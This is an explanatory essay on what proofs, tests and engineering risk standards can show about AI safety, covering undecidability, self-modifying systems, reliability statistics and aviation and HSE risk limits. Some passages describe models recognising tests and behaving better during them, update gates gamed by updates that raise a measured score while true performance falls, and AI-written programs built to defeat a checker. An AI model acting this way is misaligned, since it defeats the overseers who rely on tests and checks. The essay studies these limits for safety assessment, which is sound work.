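A loop that starts with a whole number, subtracts 1 each time round and stops at zero must end, because the number falls at every step and cannot go below zero. But nobody knows whether a loop ends if it goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. People have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

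In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) adapted the Goldbach loop to perform a forbidden action if its search ever finds a counterexample, so the program is safe only if the conjecture is true. It passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. If a program ever performs the forbidden action, someone who watches for long enough will see it, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. For some other requirements, such as eventually answering every request, no method can confirm every violation either, because a missing answer may only be late.

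But a programmer who needs a safe program could write a different one. She could stop the search after a million numbers, which would make the program provably safe because people have already checked those numbers.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same reply for AI. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that engineers can build any number of provably aligned AIs from proven components, combined in ways that preserve alignment. In one of their designs, a program called a judge examines a model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed, harmless response. The final output always passes the judge's test, as long as both programs always finish. A basic neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of calculations. An agent that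 calls the network in a loop might not, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

This design works only as well as its judge, and Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The design also examines outputs one at a time, so an agent might do harm through a series of outputs that each look acceptable.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that software verification could not guarantee a superintelligence's safety, because it works only for highly restricted programs and a superintelligence would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world. But a restricted program can control unrestricted ones. Later proofs about the seL4 kernel show that it stops programs from changing memory they have no permission to change, whatever those programs compute. Engineers can therefore prove some properties of a system that can run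 any program, if a small component enforces them. They can't prove "does not harm humans" this way, because no small component can recognise every way of harming someone.

### How much the theorems rule out

Real computers have finite memory, so in theory people could settle any question about one by trying every case, but there are usually too many cases to try. The number of possible colour pictures with 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels, has more than 362,000 digits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, which means roughly that every known method takes impractically long on some cases. It adds that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

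In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system does not show that the next is safe. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible hardware. But the theorem again rules out only a universal procedure. Many individual statements about every finite structure have short proofs, just as the proof about the traffic lights covers a run of any length.

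The busy beaver problem gives some idea of what can be proved about individual programs. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, and asks how much a machine with a given number of internal states can do before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to show how hard containment would be. At the time, experts believed that about 40 five-state machines would run for ever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of these cases with a computer-checked proof. The group needed several methods, as the halting problem would lead one to expect. It has already found a six-state machine for which the question of whether it stops depends on an unsolved problem in number theory.

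Programs seem to rarely cause trouble for a checker unless they are designed to. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This offers little reassurance if an AI is writing programs to get past a check, but people can still refuse any program that comes without a proof.

The theorem still applies if we accept a small risk of harm. HaltHarm either harms people or never does, so a procedure that could determine whether any program's chance of doing harm was below 1 per cent would also solve the halting problem. Allowing the procedure to make mistakes does not help either. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no procedure for determining whether one program is better than another, even one that makes random choices, can keep its chance of error to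 a third or less on every pair of programs.

The limits of computability therefore rule out any single procedure that could test every AI system for absolute safety or for bounded risk, but they still allow either guarantee for a system that engineers have designed so that a proof exists.

### Who checks the checker

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust the verifier that checked it. The verifier, whether software or a person, can make mistakes, so it needs its own verifier, which needs another, without end. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody knows how to verify. Having a verifier check itself does not solve the problem, because an error might cause it to approve itself. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking raises the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100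 per cent.

Yampolskiy is right that complete certainty is impossible, but his argument applies to simple addition as much as to AI. He notes that it also makes his own paper only probably correct. The regress limits what people can know about a system, so a system could still be absolutely safe even though nobody could be certain that it was.

The remaining doubt depends on the last checker in the chain, and a proof checker can be very small. HOL Light, a proof program by John Harrison, checks every step with a core of about 400 lines of code, which an experienced programmer can read and understand. For Metamath, another system for writing formal proofs, several people have written separate checkers in different programming languages. If three checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a certain false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would pass it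 would be 1 in a billion. The real chance is higher, since the programmers may share a misunderstanding or the checkers may run on the same faulty chip, but it is still far smaller than the doubt about a world model.

Making the last verifier more intelligent would be a worse solution. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system that is accurate, and that people trust to be accurate, must fail on some problems that humans can provably solve. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any system able to audit a general AI would also have to be a general AI, and would therefore need its own supervisor. That is plausible if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the AI is safe, but a small checker is enough if the AI has to supply a proof. The difficulty is then finding a proof, and nobody has one for the general safety of a large language model.

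### Systems that change themselves

A proof covers only the version of the system it was written for. If an AI can rewrite itself or keeps learning after its release, the proof may not hold for later versions.

One remedy is to start with a system that has been proven safe and let it replace itself only with a version proven both to be safe and to apply the same rule to its successor. As with the traffic lights, safety then holds after any number of changes.

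Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. He explains that the result applies Rice's theorem to the change instead of the program. His conclusion goes too far, because a system that allows only changes proven safe can still change in many ways. He would fairly count this restriction as a loss of generality, but it is a smaller loss than not changing at all.

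Moser and colleagues study a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update to an AI. An update can be a program that contains a copy of the gate, runs that copy on itself, and then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Every gate must therefore accept some updates that are not improvements or reject some that are, so a gate strict enough to accept only improvements must reject some of them.

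They also show that a gate can avoid both errors if it measures performance over a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals. The guarantee then covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. As an invented example, suppose a test covers an AI's first hour of work, and each update gains one point in that hour but loses two points later. After ten updates, the test shows a ten-point gain, but the AI is ten points worse overall.

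A further problem arises if the AI has to approve its successors by its own reasoning. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, states that no consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems) that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved more generally in 1955 that if such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", then it can also prove X.

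Gödel's theorem follows if X is a false statement such as 0 = 1. "If this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that the system never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving it safe, and is about to hand over to a successor that uses the same axioms. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If it could prove this for every action, by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that the AI cannot even affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

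An AI can vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation can prove less than the last. If the first AI starts with arithmetic and ten extra axioms, each stating that arithmetic and the axioms before it are sound, it can approve ten generations before the extra axioms run out. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless series of agents that can each justify the next without falling below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. Researchers disagree about how much this work matters for real AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the field's recent success came from statistical learning, and argues that proofs about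 an agent's environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, since both start from assumed probabilities.

Engineers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker outside the part that changes. Each new version must then come with a proof from a fixed set of axioms, and people decide whether to trust those axioms. Löb's theorem still allows proofs of particular facts about new code, such as that it never opens a valve while a tank is full. It also allows a stronger system to prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, in 2006 Harrison proved the logic of HOL Light consistent by using HOL Light with one extra axiom.

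Self-modification thus rules out a permanent safety certificate for a system that can change itself without restriction. If every change must pass a fixed check and the system cannot tamper with the checker, a guarantee of either absolute safety or bounded risk remains possible. But if the check only bounds the risk of each change, the total risk grows as changes accumulate. It is also doubtful that useful changes would pass, because training can adjust billions of parameters at once and present tools cannot verify even one version of a network that large.

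### Saying exactly what people want

All these proofs need a specification. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), includes several reasons to doubt that anyone could write one that covers everything people want.

One conjecture in moral philosophy is that no set of rules can match people's moral intuitions in all circumstances. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concerns inferring what people want from what they do. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the hope of winning, or he may want money and misjudge his chances. His purchases fit both explanations, and choosing the simpler one is not enough to tell which is right. An AI that watched him would need some further assumption about how people make mistakes.

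Even if it were clear what each person wants, different people would still want different things. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem fair. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

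If nobody can write down everything that people want, nobody can prove that an AI will always do it, or put a proven limit on the risk that it fails, since that also needs an exact statement of what counts as failure. These arguments are much weaker against a guarantee about one specified harm. People who disagree about most moral questions can still agree that a laboratory machine should never make smallpox. But a list of such harms may leave out an important one, as Dragan warned.

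### The survey's verdict

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than 40 results from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety, and rate how well established each one is. The ratings vary a good deal, even among the results most relevant to AI safety.

| Result | What it claims | Rating in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontainability | Nobody can reliably recognise and prevent harm by a superintelligence in advance | Proved |
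| Unverifiability | Nobody can fully verify proofs, software or intelligent agents | Proved |
| Limits on preference deduction | Behaviour alone does not reveal what people want | Proved |
| Uncontrollability | People cannot benefit from a superior intelligence and stay safely in control | Not rigorous, and only under degenerate conditions |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can always predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Not rigorous, and "superhuman" needs a definition |
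| Uninterruptibility | Under some conditions, nobody can switch an agent off | Not proved in general |
| Anticodifiability | No set of rules captures morality | Not proved |

The uncontrollability proof relies on self-contradictory orders, such as a command to disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same argument would apply equally to controlling another person or oneself. The proof is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular.

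Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever obtain a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second reason is much stronger, because it applies to every proof about a physical system, whereas the limits on deduction still allow valid proofs about many particular systems. They do think that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and they ask how high the probability would need to be.

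Later papers disagree about what the theorems rule out. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues from the work of Turing and Gödel that complete alignment is unattainable, and recommends a variety of competing AIs instead. This goes well beyond the theorems, which allow particular systems to be provably aligned with a stated specification. Pérez-Acle, more carefully, points out that a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It needs only a checkable rule that admits everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. For example, a company might admit only programs written in a simple language with no commands for using the network. This rule would reject many harmless programs, but the halting problem would not prevent it from working as long as the language could express the jobs the company needed.

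## What testing can show about safety

Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe in general, so developers mostly rely on tests. One serious failure shows that a system is unsafe, but it is harder to say what passing every test shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose people climb a new ladder 1,000 times and no step gives way. The failure rate could be zero, or it could be 1 in 5,000 climbs, because a ladder with that rate would get through 1,000 climbs about 82 per cent of the time. But the rate is very unlikely to be as high as 1 in 100, since such a ladder would almost certainly have failed by then.

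To find a dividing line, let p be the probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians often reject a value of p if it would give the observed record a probability below 5 per cent. The largest value that survives therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

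p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n independent trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3 in 1,000 for the ladder. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would turn up less than one time in 20. The probability that this particular ladder's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what people knew about the ladder beforehand.

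Used in reverse, the rule gives the length of clean record that a claim requires.

| Claim | Clean record needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A ladder's steps give way at most once in a million climbs | 3 million climbs | 3,000 years for a household that climbs 1,000 times a year |
| A self-driving car is involved in no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night |
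| An aircraft system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one system |

The aircraft target is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

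### Software that must almost never fail

In the early 1990s, engineers were putting software in charge of aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, and several researchers asked whether anyone could show that it was reliable enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

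Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs, in which testers removed bugs one at a time and recorded how often each program then failed. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Frequent faults show up first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

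Another idea was to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others too. When several safeguards or copies fail together because they share a weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, yet the system would be much less reliable than if failures were independent.

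Butler and Finelli concluded that people must either accept less demanding targets or give up trying to confirm them by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what someone should expect from a program that has run for a time T without failing. For an observer who started with no idea how reliable it was, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

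T/(T + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a one in a million chance of running a billion. An observer can be more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers might build a system this reliable and still not know it until people had used it for a very long time.

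A developer's past successes are a weak reason for confidence in its next product. If all n of its products so far have met a standard, and the observer began by treating every success rate as equally likely, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. Even that is optimistic, because it treats the new product as one more of the same kind, whereas an AI developer usually releases a new model because it can do things the last one could not.

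In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held. They added that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts were now whether the test equipment and the judging of results could be trusted. Butler and Finelli had similarly calculated that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the one in a billion standard after 16 days of testing.

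Language models are closer to this case than to the aircraft. A developer can quickly run a model on a million prompts, and if the rule of three applied, a million clean results would bound the failure rate at 3 in a million. The quality of the trials is therefore often a bigger problem than their number.

### Self-driving cars after 271 million miles

The car figures come from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Safer cars would take longer to test because there would be fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded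 that test-driving could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has nearly reached the first distance. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him.

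Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes every road death, regardless of fault, so this death counts. With one death in the record, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The benchmark also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's safety figures cover city streets in five urban areas. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

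### Why the calculation fits AI badly

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble real use, are independent, and all test the same unchanged system. It also assumes that nobody is searching for an input that makes the system fail. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's argument as correct, assuming that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

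A program's failure rate depends on where and how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an operating system, which may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers can list the situations a reactor's shutdown system will face and draw test cases from them, but people use a general-purpose language model for jobs its developer never thought of. If one conversation in 10,000 is of a kind the tests left out, the upper bound on the overall failure rate after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n + 1/10,000, so no number of such tests can bring the bound below 1 in 10,000. The omitted conversations may also be the most dangerous, because they are unusual.

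Someone also has to notice the failures. Anyone can see a broken step, but bad medical advice can look much like good advice. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, a million clean results bound the failure rate at 6 in a million instead of 3. The tests give no bound on any type of failure the grader never recognises.

The trials are often less independent than they look. If a developer generates a million prompts by varying 1,000 basic scenarios, they could amount to little more than 1,000 independent trials, and the bound would be closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in a million. Failures in use can also be connected, because all copies of a model have the same weaknesses and may all fail on the same input.

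Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero whenever the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. Engineers can carry over some confidence from the previous version if the change is small and they understand its effects. Retraining a language model rarely meets those conditions, and companies also change the instructions and tools around a model between versions. A million copies running day and night would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, but by then the developer might have a replacement ready. Those hours would also be real use, so the developer would learn of a catastrophic failure only after it had happened.

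Random tests estimate how common dangerous inputs are, but an attacker needs only one. If one input in a trillion makes a model explain how to build a weapon, 10 million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Once someone finds that input and publishes it, the model fails as often as people choose to use it. Red-teaming is a better test because it imitates the attacker. But when a red team finds nothing, how much that shows depends on the team's skill and time, and there is no equivalent of the rule of three to turn it into a failure rate.

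### Models that recognise tests

A system that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. No one has to build it in deliberately, because training can teach a model the signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a temptation that seems too convenient.

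Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's testing, reported that the model sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

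A clean record could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it recognises one, so only the tests it fails to recognise show how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises 99 per cent of a million tests, 10,000 useful ones remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound. Testers may not know how many it recognised, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

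Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It is not itself evidence that a model is dangerous, just as a driver who notices a police car may have been driving equally carefully before. Testers can reduce the problem by using real conversations as test material or by examining the model's internal activity, but neither method can guarantee that the model cannot tell a test from real use.

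### What "safer" can mean

Showing that a system is safer than an alternative takes less evidence than showing that it is tolerably safe. One sound meaning of "safer" is a lower failure rate across a stated mix of situations. For example, Waymo reported 0.71 crashes with injuries per million miles up to March 2026, against an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 220.6 million miles, that is about 157 crashes instead of 864, a difference far too large to be luck.

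The measured reduction depends heavily on the mix of situations. Waymo's rate was 0.70 in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles, while the human rates were 7.25 and 2.42, so the reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 62 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available and that it cannot yet adjust for the time of day.

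*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts the rate of police-reportable crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent above that of human drivers.

The choice of comparison can also change what a result means. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may mainly reflect Waymo's newer equipment, especially automatic emergency braking. This matters to someone choosing between a Waymo car and a new car with the same braking system, but less to a city that wants to know whether its streets have become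 safer, because old cars and distracted drivers are part of its traffic. The meaning of a difference in bite rates between dog breeds likewise depends on the comparison chosen.

For a system under attack, "safer" can instead mean that failures take more effort to cause. If a skilled attacker needed ten minutes to get forbidden instructions out of last year's model and needs 40 hours for this year's, many people who would have succeeded before will now give up. But 40 hours is only an upper bound, because another team might know a quicker way, and the attack may take a minute once someone publishes the method. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, compared four frontier models in 2026. Such a comparison can support a claim that one model is safer than another without showing that any of them is tolerably safe.

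### Medicines and aircraft

One could object that people already trust medicines and aircraft on statistical evidence, so rejecting the same kind of evidence for AI seems unfair.

Medicines meet the conditions fairly well. A pill's composition stays the same, one patient's reaction rarely affects another's, and a drug cannot detect that it is being tested. Trial patients may differ from later ones, for example in age, but doctors know many of the differences to look for. Even so, a trial supports only a modest claim. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain severe reaction, the bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000, so a million later patients could still include up to 1,000 who have it. Regulators can accept this risk because the drug also does good and they can withdraw it if reports of harm come in. The same bound would be much less reassuring for a failure that could harm millions of people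 at once.

Testing never established the one in a billion figure for aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation standard of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods of estimating them were not trustworthy enough. It called for good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

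People's trust in airliners also comes from measured failure rates for physical parts, designs that change little from one model to the next, and a long record of flights. If a type of aircraft has flown 300 million hours without a certain catastrophic failure, that supports a bound of one failure per 100 million hours. Passengers had to fly before such a record existed, so the history of aviation is a fair argument against demanding statistical proof before using any new technology. But early passengers could rely on engineers' understanding of the design, and nobody understands a large language model nearly as well.

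Software can sometimes support stronger claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limit that other writers had wrongly attributed to them. They proposed paying more attention to the probability that a program has no faults at all, to which good design and proofs can contribute.

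Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a small shutdown program has no faults, and believe that any fault would make it fail once in 1,000 trials. After 3,000 clean trials, they can be 99.4 per cent sure. If a fault would cause a failure only once in a million trials, the same tests leave them about 90 per cent sure. Testing can therefore strengthen a well-founded belief that a program has no serious faults, but nobody has grounds for such a belief about a large language model.

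Some AI systems are much more like medicines. A hospital could freeze one version of a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, test it on 3,000 randomly chosen scans from its own patients, and have specialists check the answers. If the program missed no fractures that needed urgent treatment, the hospital could reasonably claim that it misses such fractures in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scans, as long as the program, the scanners and the patients stayed much the same. The hospital could not make the same kind of claim for a general-purpose chatbot after 3,000 conversations without a failure, because next month's users may ask for things those conversations didn't include.

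## How engineering decides that an imperfect system is safe enough

Regulators allow aircraft, gas boilers and chemical works even though they sometimes fail and kill people. They decide how much risk they will accept, and the maker or owner has to show, largely by analysing the design, that the system stays within that limit. For aircraft, no practical test before service could confirm that a system fails catastrophically only once in a billion hours, and nobody has a proof that covers a whole aircraft.

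### The aviation target

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by the harm they would cause and sets a lower maximum probability for the more harmful ones.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
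| Major | Distress and possible injuries, a crew less able to cope | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from the accident record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the target was fewer than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each was a hundredth of the target, or one in a billion flight hours. The 100 is only a round number. A new design with 1,000 such conditions, each just meeting the limit, would have a total risk ten times the target.

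Engineers estimate these probabilities from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures can combine. The data are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures. It also treats the numbers as guidelines, and a design that meets them may still be unacceptable.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers calculate it to be. They must assume that any one part could fail on any flight. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and a manufacturer can't use a probability calculation to argue for an exception. This rule gives some protection against bad estimates. If engineers believe that a bolt breaks once in 10 billion hours and are wrong by a factor of 1,000, the aircraft should still survive when the bolt breaks.

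### Tolerable risk and the duty to reduce it

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes limits on the risk that work activities may impose on a person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. In 2025 HSE was moving this framework to new web pages and said it did not intend to change the principles.

| Annual risk of death | Region | What the owner must do |
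|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Keep to established good practice |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for members of the public, because other people impose the risk on them. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the annual risk of death for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, well inside the tolerable region.

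For most owners, the duty to reduce risk therefore matters more than the limits. The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, takes its legal meaning from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* recounts, the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when the burden is only slightly greater than the risk.

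Suppose 20 people work for 20 years beside a machine that gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and a guard would halve that risk. The guard would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths over the 20 years (20 × 20 × 1/20,000). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so the guard's benefit is about £33,000. The guidance also mentioned a suggestion that an owner might have to spend up to ten times the benefit where the risk is high. At that extreme, the owner would have to buy the guard at any price up to £330,000.

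Whether a risk is tolerable therefore depends on what more the owner could reasonably do, as well as on the size of the risk. A factory owner who refuses to buy a useful £500 guard may be breaking the law, while an owner with more dangerous machines who has already done everything reasonable is not. The withdrawn guidance reduced the duty to two questions for the owner: what more can I do, and why have I not done it?

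HSE also has a criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure is based on Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from the chemical and oil installations to be just tolerable after improvements. The chemical-site guidance extended the criterion to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that killed 500 people would then be intolerable at a frequency above 1 in 50,000 per year.

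For an accident that killed 8 billion people, the same formula gives about 1 in 800 billion per year. That figure is not a credible standard, since HSE doubts that the criterion is valid even for a burst dam. The formula also treats human extinction as just a large number of deaths and leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

People care about who bears a risk as well as how large it is. In the late 1990s, gas use killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain per year, which is below the broadly acceptable limit. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were saving money on safety checks while their tenants bore the risk.

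### Designing for failure

The FAA lists eleven principles for designs that can survive failures, and warns that using only one of them is seldom enough.

A safety margin makes a part stronger than it should need to be. If a ladder's steps have to bear 150 kilograms and the maker builds them to bear 450, the ladder can survive a heavier user, some corrosion or a mistake in the calculations. Margins work best where the danger grows steadily with something engineers can measure, such as weight. A threefold margin is much harder to define for a computer program, where one wrong character can change the result completely.

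Some systems fail into a harmless state. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. This works because a stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. When two programs disagree about the wing flaps on an Airbus A310, the flap system disconnects and the pilots land by a backup procedure, so the design also depends on the aircraft being able to fly without that system.

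Containment limits how far a failure spreads. A fire door does this for a building, and the owner of a chemical plant can do it by storing less of a poisonous gas. Containment reduces the loss from a failure without making the failure less likely, so it is useful even when engineers don't know what will go wrong.

Repair makes a backup much more valuable, but only if someone notices that the backup has failed. Suppose a pump and its backup each break about once in 10,000 hours. If engineers test the backup only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken without anyone knowing about 5 per cent of the time, and the main pump will fail with no working backup about once in 200,000 hours. If they test the backup every 10 hours and repair it at once, this will happen about once in 20 million hours, which is 100 times less often with the same pumps.

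### Three safeguards and one shared fault

Redundancy means having several parts that can each do the same job. Suppose a chemical tank has three safeguards against overflowing, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

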